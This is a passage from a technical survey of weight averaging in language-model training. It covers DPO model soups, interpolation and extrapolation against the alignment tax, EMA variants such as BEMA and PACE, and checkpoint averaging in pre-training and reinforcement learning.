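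$$\log\pi(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y) - \log Z(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\pi_i(y\mid x) - \log Z(x)$$

The reference terms cancel, so averaging the policies' log-probabilities is equivalent to averaging their rewards. Averaging the weights gives the same result to first order, as with any model soup. A DPO soup is therefore roughly the policy that an ensemble of the runs' implicit reward models would produce, and should share that ensemble's strengths and weaknesses.

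The same approximation explains interpolation between the reference policy and a tuned policy:

$$\log\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \approx \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \lambda\,\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

This is the policy that would maximise DPO's objective for the same reward, with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Moving the weights halfway back to the SFT model acts like doubling the KL penalty, without retraining. Keeping an eleventh of the DPO change, as Step-Audio-AQAA may have done, acts like making the penalty eleven times as strong. The approximation is less reliable when training has moved the weights further.

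An equal average of DPO runs combines both effects. If four runs have task vectors of equal length, with a cosine of 0.5 between each pair, the mean has 79% of that length, so averaging acts partly like a stronger KL penalty.

### Soups from the preference stage

Developers have averaged both separate preference-tuning runs and models from a single run. Meta averaged separate DPO runs for Llama 3. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* describes an equal average of three models from different phases of one DPO-Positive run. The team compared this with two other merging methods, TIES and Model Stock, on a set of Polish benchmarks, and the plain average consistently did best. The run used a constant learning rate, so its weights would still have been fluctuating at the end, which favours checkpoint averaging. The team also tried adding the original base model to the average, and it averaged separate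 SFT runs before the preference stage. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025) reports that linear merging remained the main method after both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a wider search on an Italian-English model with 16 billion parameters. The team trained the SFT model with Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, and saved 16 checkpoints, one every 100 steps. It then built soups from the SFT model and two to six of these checkpoints. Some soups gave the checkpoints small equal weights so that the SFT model dominated, and others gave them larger equal weights. Others used weights that rose or fell from early checkpoints to late ones.

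The results were broadly similar, but one of the soups that gave most of the weight to the SFT model did slightly but consistently better, and the team released it. Such a soup keeps only a small part of the preference update. If the SFT model had a weight of 0.7 and three checkpoints had 0.1 each, for example, the soup would keep 30% of the checkpoints' average change. The results therefore favour a small update, but they don't show that averaging several checkpoints was necessary, since interpolating between the SFT model and a single checkpoint might have worked as well.

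*EngGPT2* reports that between the SFT stage and the preference stage, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rose from 50.7 to 57.3, and the score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 53 to 70. These figures do not separate the effect of the soup from that of preference training.

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) compares merging SFT checkpoints with merging DPO checkpoints in multilingual models, aiming to combine general ability and safety. Averaged over four merging methods, merging DPO checkpoints improved general performance by 2.8% and safety by 2.2% over the base model. Merging SFT checkpoints raised general performance by more, about 6%, but produced 4.6% more harmful responses than training one model on a mixture with 15% safety data. The benefit varied by language. TIES reduced harmful responses in Russian by 15%, while English benefited least from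 merging DPO checkpoints.

Sasaki and Sato offer a possible reason why DPO models with different purposes merge well. The preferred and rejected responses in a pair share many tokens, and the gradients for those tokens partly cancel, so the remaining gradient affects few parameters. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of each pair's gradient was close to zero. On GPT-2, interference between a helpfulness task and a harmlessness task was 11 to 35 times lower with DPO than with SFT.

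Low interference helps when the averaged models have learned different things. It provides little evidence about a soup of runs on the same task, whose updates would be expected to overlap. Few studies seem to have tested that kind of soup directly, and the closest evidence comes from the SFT soups. Preference tuning may leave more variation for averaging to remove than a typical SFT stage does, judging by the spread Li found between DPO seeds in one sweep.

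### Averaging the reference policy between rounds

A developer can also average policies to get a better reference policy, without releasing the average. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) does this for iterative DPO, in which each round's policy generates the responses for the next round of preference data. In the standard version, the latest policy also becomes the next reference, so if wrong labels damage a policy, further training keeps the next policy close to the damaged one.

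TPMM-DPO replaces that anchor with a weighted average of the policies so far:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_t a_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad a_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_t a_t = 1$$

It learns the weights $a_t$ from preference data while keeping the policies fixed. The training objective is to make the average of the policies rank preferred responses above rejected ones. An added entropy term spreads the weight across policies, because without it the weight tends to concentrate on a single one.

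The experiments used a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, 12,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and three rounds of training. A reward model labelled the new pairs in each round, and Fu and Xue swapped 10% of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano then compared each policy's responses with those of the SFT model. The table gives win rates in percent, with responses to prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback, in the last column:

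| Reference policy for the next round | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy (standard iterative DPO) | 61.5 | 59.7 | 51.1 |
| Equal average of policies | 62.4 | 63.7 | 57.2 |
| Average with learned weights | 62.9 | 68.4 | 58.7 |

Standard iterative DPO got worse in the third round, and both averages prevented this. The improvement does not seem to come from longer responses alone. In a length-corrected comparison against GPT-4.1-nano's responses, the standard method fell from 28.7% to 23.4% between the second and third rounds, while the equal average reached 31.6% and the learned average 38.8%.

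The equal average won 63.7% of comparisons with the SFT model, less than the 65.9% for rDPO, which changes the loss to allow for wrong labels. The average with learned weights did beat rDPO, but its win rate depended on the strength of the entropy term. It was 63.0% with no entropy term and 64.8% with a strong one, which made the weights nearly equal. The 68.4% in the table came from the best of six strengths. Since the paper uses the same win rates to report the choice of strength and the final result, some of the lead over rDPO may come from picking the best of the six.

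Fu and Xue attribute the benefit to less accumulation of label noise, and they repeated the experiment with different shares of swapped labels:

| Share of labels swapped | Standard DPO, round 1 | Standard DPO, round 3 | Learned average, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

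Swapping 70% of the labels makes most of them wrong, and the averaged reference then slows the decline but does not stop it. With no labels swapped, it still gains 6.9 points in the third round, so noise from the swaps cannot explain that gain.

A simpler explanation is that using the average as the reference keeps training closer to the SFT model than using the latest policy does. Keeping the SFT model as the reference in every round would test this, but the main comparison includes no such baseline. The results are good evidence that the choice of reference affects stability across rounds, but weaker evidence that averaging is the best way to choose it. The experiments also do not test releasing an averaged DPO model, because the final model is the policy from the last round.

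### Interpolation and the alignment tax

When preference tuning causes forgetting, researchers call the loss the alignment tax. Interpolation back towards the SFT model is an obvious remedy.

A quadratic loss shows why averaging could be a favourable trade between preference gains and older abilities. Suppose the SFT model is at the minimum of the loss for older abilities and the tuned model is at the minimum of the loss for preferences. A model that is a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the SFT model to the tuned model suffers $\lambda^2$ of the damage to older abilities and keeps $1-(1-\lambda)^2$ of the preference gain. Halfway, the model would keep 75% of the gain and suffer 25% of the damage.

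This depends on the tuned model having reached its optimum. If preference quality would have kept improving up to $\lambda = 1.5$, the halfway model keeps only 62.5% of the gain. If quality rises linearly, it keeps half, and interpolation loses its advantage in preference quality.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, tested one-off merging on three models. They trained each model with DPO on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then merged it with its starting version. The benchmark average in the table covers abilities such as mathematics, coding and reading. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 use a GPT-4 model to judge preference. OnDARE is a training method that Lu and colleagues propose as an alternative to merging at the end.

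| Model | Version | Benchmark average | MT-Bench (1–10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Before DPO | 41.8 | 4.37 | 3.99 |
| | After DPO | 41.8 | 4.59 | 4.79 |
| | DPO, then linear merge | 42.0 | 4.56 | 3.83 |
| | DPO with OnDARE | 42.3 | 4.83 | 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Before DPO | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.71 |
| | After DPO | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.66 |
| | DPO, then linear merge | 58.2 | 6.90 | 10.01 |
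| | DPO with OnDARE | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before DPO | 57.7 | 7.97 | 22.92 |
| | After DPO | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.10 |
| | DPO, then linear merge | 56.8 | 8.15 | 24.12 |
| | DPO with OnDARE | 59.3 | 8.23 | 25.67 |

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, DPO left the benchmark average unchanged or raised it, so on average there was no alignment tax for one-off merging to reduce. Scores fell only in individual areas. The smallest model, for instance, fell from 70.8 to 67.5 on agent tasks and from 52.2 to 50.8 on reading comprehension. Lu and colleagues nevertheless summarise one-off merging as reducing the alignment tax while lowering preference scores.

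For both Qwen models, linear merging erased the entire AlpacaEval gain and left the score slightly below its level before DPO. For Llama, it kept the preference gain but lowered the benchmark average below that of both models it combined. TIES and DARE, which drop part of each update before merging, did better on some measures but also lowered the Qwen models' AlpacaEval scores by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

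Raising $\beta$, which strengthens the penalty, improved the benchmark average and lowered both preference scores, as one would expect if interpolation and $\beta$ control the same distance.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) covered more kinds of forgetting in *CapTrack*, which combines 28 benchmarks into measures of what a model knows, how it behaves by default and how reliably it follows instructions. They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data. With matched training conditions, SFT reduced the scores by 12.7% on average and DPO by 2.7%.

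DPO after SFT reversed some of the forgetting. In Llama models trained on legal data, instruction following was 13.5% below its original level after SFT and only 1.7% below after DPO. The term "alignment tax" can therefore mislead if it suggests that forgetting always comes from preference tuning. DPO still caused some model families to lose about 9% in languages other than English.

Thede and colleagues merged each fine-tuned model with the original by interpolating between their weights, mainly after SFT and with TIES. Giving the fine-tuned weights a larger share improved performance on legal tasks but increased forgetting. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, plain interpolation and several versions of TIES and DARE all showed this trade-off. LoRA, which they used as another way to limit the update, showed it too.

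The same pattern appeared on that Llama model when the original was merged with a DPO model, with a model trained by SFT and then DPO, or with both the SFT model and the DPO model in a three-way merge. The most promising order was to merge the SFT model with the original and then run DPO, which recovered some of the legal performance lost in the merge and kept some of the protection against forgetting. Thede and colleagues tested DPO merging on only this model, but the result fits their broader finding that merging moves a model along the trade-off without eliminating the trade-off.

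Interpolation is still useful because developers can test many values of $\lambda$ after a single training run, whereas testing many values of $\beta$ requires many runs. But a gain in retained abilities is evidence that the merged model is better overall only if the preference score has not dropped.

### Adding the SFT direction at every step

One-off merging can only choose among models on a line, and Lu and colleagues reasoned that merging during training could take the policy somewhere better. Their online merging optimisers modify every update. Let $\Delta^{(t)}$ be the update that the ordinary optimiser, AdamW, proposes at step $t$, and let $\tau_{\text{SFT}}$ be the task vector from the pre-trained model to the SFT model. The OnDARE version is

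$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,F\big(\Delta^{(t)}\big) + \alpha\,F\big(\tau_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

where $F$ keeps each entry with probability $p$ and sets the others to zero. OnTIES, the other version, keeps the largest entries instead and resolves conflicts of sign between the two vectors.

OnDARE was the only method in the comparison to improve the benchmark average over ordinary DPO and raise both preference scores on all three models. The benchmark average rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and the AlpacaEval gains ranged from 0.05 to 1.57 points. For Llama, the starting model was Meta's released instruct model, which had already gone through preference tuning, so its "SFT direction" included more than SFT.

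The optimisers also helped when the KL penalty was very weak. At $\beta = 0.001$, ordinary DPO reduced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MT-Bench score from 6.97 to 6.25, while OnTIES kept it above 6.9. With KTO, another preference-tuning method, both optimisers improved the benchmark average and MT-Bench. With IPO, they raised MT-Bench but lowered the benchmark average by about a point.

Lu and colleagues varied how often they merged, to connect online merging with merging at the end. When they increased the interval from 5 to 200 steps, MT-Bench scores fell towards those of ordinary DPO, and the benchmark average fell less. Frequent merging therefore seems to matter more for preference scores than for preventing forgetting, which is surprising for a method meant to reduce the alignment tax.

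The update rule leaves some doubt about why the method works. It pushes the policy slightly further in the direction that SFT took, rather than pulling it back towards the SFT model. After $T$ steps, the expected total push is $\alpha p T\,\tau_{\text{SFT}}$. The paper reports that $\alpha = 5\times10^{-7}$ gives the best benchmark average. Even with $p = 1$ and a separate step for each of the 61,000 pairs, one pass over the data would add only about 3% of the SFT task vector.

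Much of the effect could therefore come from $F$, which randomly discards parts of the ordinary update. Training remained stable even when $F$ discarded 99.95% of the entries at each step. With $\alpha = 0$, the rule reduces to a form of gradient dropout like ChildTuning, which Lu and colleagues included as a baseline. On Llama, ChildTuning improved AlpacaEval by 1.04 points and the benchmark average by 0.2, compared with 1.57 and 1.3 for OnDARE. So dropout accounts for some of the preference gain on Llama, and the rest may come from the SFT direction or from better-tuned settings.

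The method also has practical drawbacks. The optimiser has to keep a copy of the SFT task vector in memory, and large values of $\alpha$ made training unstable. The most extreme setting reduced the MT-Bench score to 1.00, the lowest possible.

### Extrapolating past the tuned model

If moving from the tuned model back towards the SFT model lowers preference scores, moving further away from the SFT model may raise them. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* and called the method ExPO. It uses the interpolation formula with $\lambda$ above 1. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the new model is 1.5 times as far from the SFT model as the tuned model is, which is like reducing the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ by a third.

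Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve published models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters that had been tuned with DPO or reinforcement learning. They chose $\lambda$ between 1.1 and 1.5 for each model, using a separate reward model to score responses to held-out prompts. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench without further training. For example, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 rose from 21.2% to 25.7%. Scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks also rose slightly overall, so extrapolation caused no obvious alignment tax.

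Part of the improvement came from longer responses. The mean gain on AlpacaEval across the twelve models was 4.4 points without length correction and 2.1 points with it. The task vector contains a bias towards length as well as real improvements, and extrapolation amplifies both.

A controlled experiment shows more about what ExPO exploits. The team trained one SFT model, which scored 8.7%, with DPO on different shares of the UltraFeedback data and then extrapolated each result:

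| Share of preference data | After DPO (%) | After extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

These are AlpacaEval scores corrected for length. DPO on 5% of the data hardly changed the score, but extrapolating along the resulting weight change added more than five points. The model trained on 20% of the data and then extrapolated beat the model trained on all of it. The ranking among the extrapolated models is less certain, since each row comes from one training run.

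ExPO's success implies that many preference-tuned models stop too early along the direction that training found. Both the KL penalty and short training could cause this. More training may not work as well as extrapolation, however. When Zheng and colleagues kept the 20% data share and raised the learning rate or the number of epochs, the tuned model's reward improved somewhat but stayed below the best extrapolated reward, and extrapolation then added less. The more heavily trained models also produced much longer responses after a small extrapolation, without a matching rise in reward. Further training had apparently changed the direction in which the weights moved as well as the distance, and increased the length bias.

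ExPO needs a task vector from preference training. Extrapolating from a pre-trained model through its SFT version made responses worse. Extrapolation also failed for pairs of separately trained models, and for two SFT models with different bases it could destroy the model. By contrast, Ramé and colleagues' WARP moves policies back towards their starting point during reinforcement learning.

The shorter update may be a disadvantage for soups of DPO models. If the runs stopped too early, averaging them moves the model back toward its starting weights when it should move further away, which could hide a benefit from noise reduction. In the example with four runs and a cosine of 0.5, multiplying the averaged task vector by 1.26 would restore the original length. A fair comparison between a soup and a single run would therefore also try values of $\lambda$ above 1 for both.

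## Moving averages within a training run

Checkpoint averaging and EMA need only one training run, unlike a soup of several SFT or DPO runs. The averaged copy normally doesn't affect the weights being trained, though some reinforcement-learning methods use an EMA as the reference policy. A developer who saves checkpoints can also compute the average after the run and try several averaging windows.

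A moving average of the weights mainly cancels the noise from computing each update on a small batch of examples. The amount of that noise left at the end of a run depends on the learning rate.

### An EMA with a rate of 0.01

Take $\alpha = 0.99$, so that each update replaces 1% of the average with the current weights. If the average starts at the initial weights $\theta^{(0)}$, applying the update rule $t$ times gives

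$$\theta_{\text{EMA}}^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\alpha^{j}\,\theta^{(t-j)} + \alpha^{t}\,\theta^{(0)}$$

In an exponential moving average with decay $\alpha = 0.99$, weights from $j$ steps ago count $0.99^j$ times as much as the current ones. This factor falls to one half after $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.99 \approx 69$ steps, which is the half-life of the average. The mean age of the averaged weights is $\alpha/(1-\alpha) = 99$ steps.

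If each step's weights carried independent noise, the average would keep only a small fraction of its variance:

$$(1-\alpha)^2\sum_{j\ge 0}\alpha^{2j} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha} = \frac{0.01}{1.99} \approx 0.5\%$$

An equal average of the last 199 steps has the same mean age and removes the same amount of noise.

Real noise is not independent, because each step starts from where the last one ended. If neighbouring steps have correlation $r$, and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, the remaining variance is

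$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\cdot\frac{1+\alpha r}{1-\alpha r}$$

That is 9% for $r = 0.9$ and 50% for $r = 0.99$. On a quadratic loss, each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies a deviation in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so $r = 1-\eta\lambda$. An EMA therefore removes noise well in steep directions, where deviations shrink quickly, and poorly in flat ones.

### The lag behind moving weights

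Because weights drift as well as fluctuate, an average of past weights lags behind the current ones. If the weights move by the same amount at every step, this EMA ends up 99 steps behind. In a fine-tuning run of 300 steps with steady movement, it covers only 69% of the distance from the starting model by the end. It acts much like interpolation with $\lambda = 0.69$, so a better score may come from staying closer to the starting model rather than from less noise. With $\alpha = 0.999$ and the same 300 steps, the starting model would still make up 74% of the average.

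An EMA also retains small contributions from old weights, whereas an equal average over a fixed window drops them. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and found that an equal average of eight checkpoints had a lower validation loss than either of two EMAs.

### Averaging as a form of learning-rate decay

Lowering the learning rate also reduces noise, and the two methods are closely related. Number the checkpoints from 0 to $k$, and let $c_i$ be the share of checkpoint $i$ in their average $\bar\theta$. The change from one checkpoint to the next is present in every later checkpoint, so the average keeps a part $s_j$ of the change that led to checkpoint $j$:

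$$\bar\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_{j-1}), \qquad s_j = c_j + c_{j+1} + \dots + c_k$$

An equal average of five checkpoints keeps 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the four changes between them, from earliest to latest, so it shrinks later changes more, as a linearly decaying learning rate does. An exponential moving average (EMA) with a rate of 0.01 keeps 1% of the latest update, about half of the 69th most recent and nearly all of the much older ones.

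The likeness is not exact, because the optimiser computed these changes at the points that the constant-rate run visited. A run with a falling learning rate would have visited other points, with different gradients. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) show in *QAM* that a better choice of shares can remove all of this difference on a quadratic loss without gradient noise. For example, the exact shares for imitating a run that takes two-thirds of its first step and one-third of its second are 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, whereas an equal average gives each of the three checkpoints one-third. For other losses no rule is exact in general, because two different losses can produce identical checkpoints at a constant learning rate and still lead to different endpoints under decay.

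Why a gain from averaging may vanish against a well-decayed run follows from the noise that a constant learning rate leaves. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$ and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the weights settles at

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\lambda-\eta\lambda^2} \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

Averaging ten widely spaced checkpoints cuts the variance that training noise adds to the weights to about a tenth. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth and training until the weights settle does the same, and averaging then removes much less. In Zhou and colleagues' pre-training runs of GPT-2 and Llama-style models with up to 2 billion parameters, averaged weights had a clearly lower loss than the live weights while the learning rate was high, and the gap closed as the learning rate fell.

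The right baseline for checkpoint averaging is therefore a run with a well-chosen decay schedule. Even if the two perform equally well, averaging at a constant learning rate spares the developer from deciding in advance when training will end.

### What the checkpoints of one run share

Zhou and colleagues model late training as a valley with steep walls and a nearly flat floor. The weights drift slowly along the floor while bouncing between the walls. In their runs, the midpoint between two neighbouring checkpoints had a lower loss than either checkpoint, as expected if the two lay on opposite walls. The loss fell steadily from one average of eight checkpoints to the next, so averaging had removed most of the bouncing.

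They also report that one direction accounts for more than 94% of the variance among five successive averages, and take this as a sign of steady progress along the floor. This evidence is weaker because successive averages share seven of their eight checkpoints. A high-dimensional random walk with no preferred direction would reach about 96% after the same smoothing.

In the valley model, an average of $N$ checkpoints keeps at most the following share of the bouncing variance:

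$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest correlation that remains between neighbouring checkpoints. Ten checkpoints reduce the variance to 10% if $\varepsilon$ is near zero but only to 30% if it is 0.5. Wider spacing lowers $\varepsilon$, at the price of older weights and more lag.

No practical spacing between checkpoints lets averaging remove a deviation along the valley floor. A run can drift to one side in a nearly flat direction and stay there for thousands of steps, so its late checkpoints all share the deviation, and so does their average. A run with another seed drifts differently, and averaging the two runs can cancel part of the deviation. This is one reason why checkpoints from the same run add less diversity than separate runs, and it is consistent with the weaker result that Ramé and colleagues got from two checkpoints of one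 reward-model run. Checkpoint averaging therefore probably reduces variation between runs much less than it reduces oscillation within a run.

### BEMA: correcting the average

Fine-tuning often uses small batches, because good data are scarce and small batches allow more updates. This makes the updates noisy, and the quality of generated text can swing even when the next-token loss is low. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so one wrong token can make everything after it worse. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) proposes BEMA, or bias-corrected EMA, an average designed to remove these swings without lagging behind training.

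The correction comes from the quadratic model. Take a single weight, a loss with curvature $a$ and a minimum at $\mu$. In continuous time, gradient descent moves the weight at speed $a(\mu-\theta)$, plus noise. Adding up the movement over a run of length $T$ gives $\theta_T-\theta_0 = aT(\mu-\bar\theta)$ plus noise, where $\bar\theta$ is the average weight over the run. Solving for the minimum gives the estimate

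$$\hat\mu = \bar\theta + \frac{\theta_T-\theta_0}{aT}$$

Suppose there is no noise and $aT = 1$. The run gets 63% of the way to the minimum, and its average gets only 37% of the way. The correction adds the missing 63%, so the corrected average lies well beyond the final weights. Within this model, no unbiased estimate has a lower expected squared error.

The curvature of a language model's loss is different in every direction and too expensive to measure. BEMA replaces $1/(aT)$ with a single factor that shrinks as training goes on. With the recommended settings, the rule is

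$$\theta_{\text{BEMA}}^{(t)} = \theta_{\text{EMA}}^{(t)} + (10+t)^{-0.2}\,\big(\theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}\big)$$

Block and Zhang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on about 930,000 Tülu 3 SFT examples, with a constant learning rate, batches of 256 and two seeds. They tested it on 64 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, 128 problems from GSM8K and 64 questions from each of 14 high-school subjects in MMLU, sampling 50 responses per question. On BoolQ and GSM8K, BEMA reached higher peak scores than either the plain EMA or the live weights, and in fewer steps. On MMLU, it beat the plain EMA. Changing the exponent from −0.2 to −0.1, which strengthens the correction, made performance on BoolQ collapse. Gemma3-1B also gained substantially on BoolQ, while Llama3.2-1B gained less.

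Averaging still helped when the learning rate decayed to zero or to 30% of its peak, and a constant rate with BEMA did best. That seems to contradict the idea that decay and averaging have the same effect.

The settings suggest another explanation, however. The run lasted about 7,300 steps, and the EMA took in new weights only every 400 steps, 18 times in all. In the version with the best benchmark scores, the current weights' share in each update fell from 5% to 1%. Under the published update rule, the starting model still made up about 70% of the EMA at the end, and the correction added 17% of the total change in weights, so the BEMA model would have kept less than half of what fine-tuning changed.

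BEMA may have beaten the live weights partly because it stayed closer to the pre-trained model, and the plain EMA partly because it did not stay quite so close. Two other findings fit this explanation. The version with the best benchmark scores had a markedly higher next-token loss than versions with a faster EMA. Results were also much worse when Block and Zhang started averaging after 500 or 1,000 steps instead of from the pre-trained weights. Interpolating a single late checkpoint back towards the pre-trained weights would test this explanation.

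### PACE: training for the average

BEMA leaves the run alone and corrects the copy. Au and Block (2026), in *Training for the Model You Return*, instead change the optimiser, on the grounds that the developer will use the average and not the final weights. They treat training as a control problem: choose small nudges to the live weights that bring the final average as close as possible to the minimum, with a penalty on large nudges. The exact solution depends on unknown quantities such as the curvature. Their practical version, PACE, takes an ordinary step with the optimiser AdamW and then adds a pull towards the EMA:

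$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta_{\text{AdamW}}^{(t)} + g_t\odot\big(\theta_{\text{EMA}}^{(t-1)}-\theta^{(t-1)}\big)$$

The strength $g_t$ has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each weight, and $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The pull weakens over time and is stronger for weights whose recent gradients were small. With $g_t = 0$, PACE is AdamW with an ordinary EMA.

Au and Block fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on conversation data. On all three, PACE at a constant learning rate had a lower validation loss than AdamW and the ordinary EMA with their best decay schedules. Adding decay to PACE usually improved it further. The ranking was the same when they pre-trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Averaging therefore does more than make up for a missing decay schedule, at least for models of this size.

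However, the experiments measure validation loss, not the quality of generated responses. Most of the main runs used one seed, though repeats with three seeds kept the same order. The theoretical guarantee is also loose. For convex losses, Au and Block prove an error bound that shrinks with training as fast as the one for plain stochastic gradient descent, but with an extra factor of $\sqrt{2-\beta}/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the EMA's rate. At $\beta = 0.01$, that factor is about 141. For quadratic losses, they prove the stronger result that a suitable pull makes the average's long-run error strictly lower than it would be without a pull.

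In PACE, unlike in ordinary averaging, the average affects training, so a developer who wants to try another averaging window or pull strength has to train again.

### Evidence from pre-training

Most measurements of checkpoint averaging come from pre-training, where runs are much longer than in SFT or DPO and the learning rate is often constant for most of the run. These measurements are direct evidence about oscillation within a run, but only indirect evidence about post-training.

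*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* tracks seven Japanese-English models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores kept rising and falling between neighbouring checkpoints in all nine task categories except machine translation. Late in training, the models' answers to many questions still switched between right and wrong, and larger models did not reliably fluctuate less. Over the last fifth of the checkpoints, the largest model had a mean overall score of 0.477 with a standard deviation of 0.006. In one setting, averaging neighbouring checkpoints raised the mean to 0.483 and lowered the standard deviation to 0.004.

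Part of this smoothing is automatic, because two successive averages of 20 checkpoints share 19 of them and can hardly score very differently. The higher mean is more informative because, to first order, a weight-averaged model should only match the mean score of its checkpoints. The extra 0.006 therefore suggests a benefit from curvature, like the one in the quadratic argument for soups.

Averaging should help most at a constant learning rate. Wang and colleagues tested QAM's shares on such checkpoints from SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and OpenEuroLLM Prelude (9 billion), using 15 tasks and nine combinations of window and decay shape for each model. The merged models beat the latest checkpoint in 219 of 270 comparisons and the best checkpoint in the window in 147. The second result is stronger than it looks, because the best checkpoint was picked separately for each task by its score on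 that task. But all 270 comparisons come from two training runs, and none involves a run with a decayed learning rate.

The same experiments show that too wide a window can lower the scores of standard merges. On Prelude, standard merges of 40 checkpoints spanning 1.56 trillion tokens, including a plain equal average, scored more than 30 points below QAM's on mathematics, partly because of a failure in generating answers. For the same decay shape, QAM puts most of the weight on about ten checkpoints in the middle of the window. When the standard merges used their best window and shares, the gap on GSM8K shrank to about two points.

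Zhou and colleagues found a smaller gain for Pythia-12B. An equal average of ten late checkpoints raised the mean score on four benchmarks from 56.88 to 57.07. Extrapolating along the path of successive averages raised it to 57.47. They chose how far to extrapolate using the average benchmark score, so some of that gain may come from selection.

In 2026, two developers came to different conclusions about merging checkpoints at the end of pre-training. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean-English model with 688 billion parameters. The team averaged its last six checkpoints, which were 25 steps (about 1.6 billion tokens) apart, giving more weight to the later ones. The team reports that the average was consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in the window, but gives no scores in its account of the merge.

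Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, do give scores. They built 22 merges of checkpoints from Soofi S, a model with about 30 billion parameters, and in the end kept an unmerged one. Bits per byte, in the last two columns, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Model | English accuracy (%) | German accuracy (%) | English bits per byte | German bits per byte |
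|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged checkpoint the team kept | 77.39 | 80.10 | 0.4390 | 0.3656 |
| Equal average of 13 checkpoints, from the kept one onwards | 77.28 | 80.34 | 0.4396 | 0.3637 |
| Weighted average of 16 checkpoints, up to the kept one | 77.37 | 80.27 | 0.4397 | 0.3641 |

The average of 13 checkpoints ranked best overall, with a small gain in German and a small loss in English. However, it includes up to 0.3 trillion tokens of further training, so its results reflect both averaging and more data. The average of 16 checkpoints better isolates the effect of averaging. It gained 0.17 points in German and lost 0.02 in English, and ranked highest among three averages that weighted those checkpoints differently.

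The learning rate may explain part of the difference between the two reports. SK Telecom's team merged checkpoints saved while the learning rate was a tenth of its peak, whereas the 16 Soofi S checkpoints were saved at a hundredth. If the noise in the weights is roughly proportional to the learning rate, averaging had much less noise to remove from Soofi S. But without scores for A.X K2, the gain that SK Telecom calls consistent could be as small as the one for Soofi S.

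## Averaging in reinforcement learning

An average of weights can also replace the fixed SFT model as the reference policy, so that it influences every update through the KL penalty. PACE also pulls a model towards an average, but it acts directly on the weights rather than on the output distribution, as the KL penalty does.

### A reference that moves with the policy

One option is to use an EMA of the policy's own weights as the reference. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derived how far such a reference lags behind the policy. Let $d_t = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_{\text{EMA}}^{(t)}$ be the lag. While the lag is small, the KL divergence grows with its square, so the penalty pulls the policy back in proportion to the lag. Along one direction in weight space, the update is

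$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} + \eta g - \eta\beta f\,d_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ the gradient of the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The factor $f$ measures how sharply the output distribution changes in that direction (it is an eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix). If the EMA keeps a share $\alpha$ of its old value at each step, the lag follows

$$d_{t+1} = (\alpha - \eta\beta f)\,d_t + \eta g$$

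and, if $g$ and $f$ stay constant, it settles at

$$d^* = \frac{\eta g}{1-\alpha+\eta\beta f}$$

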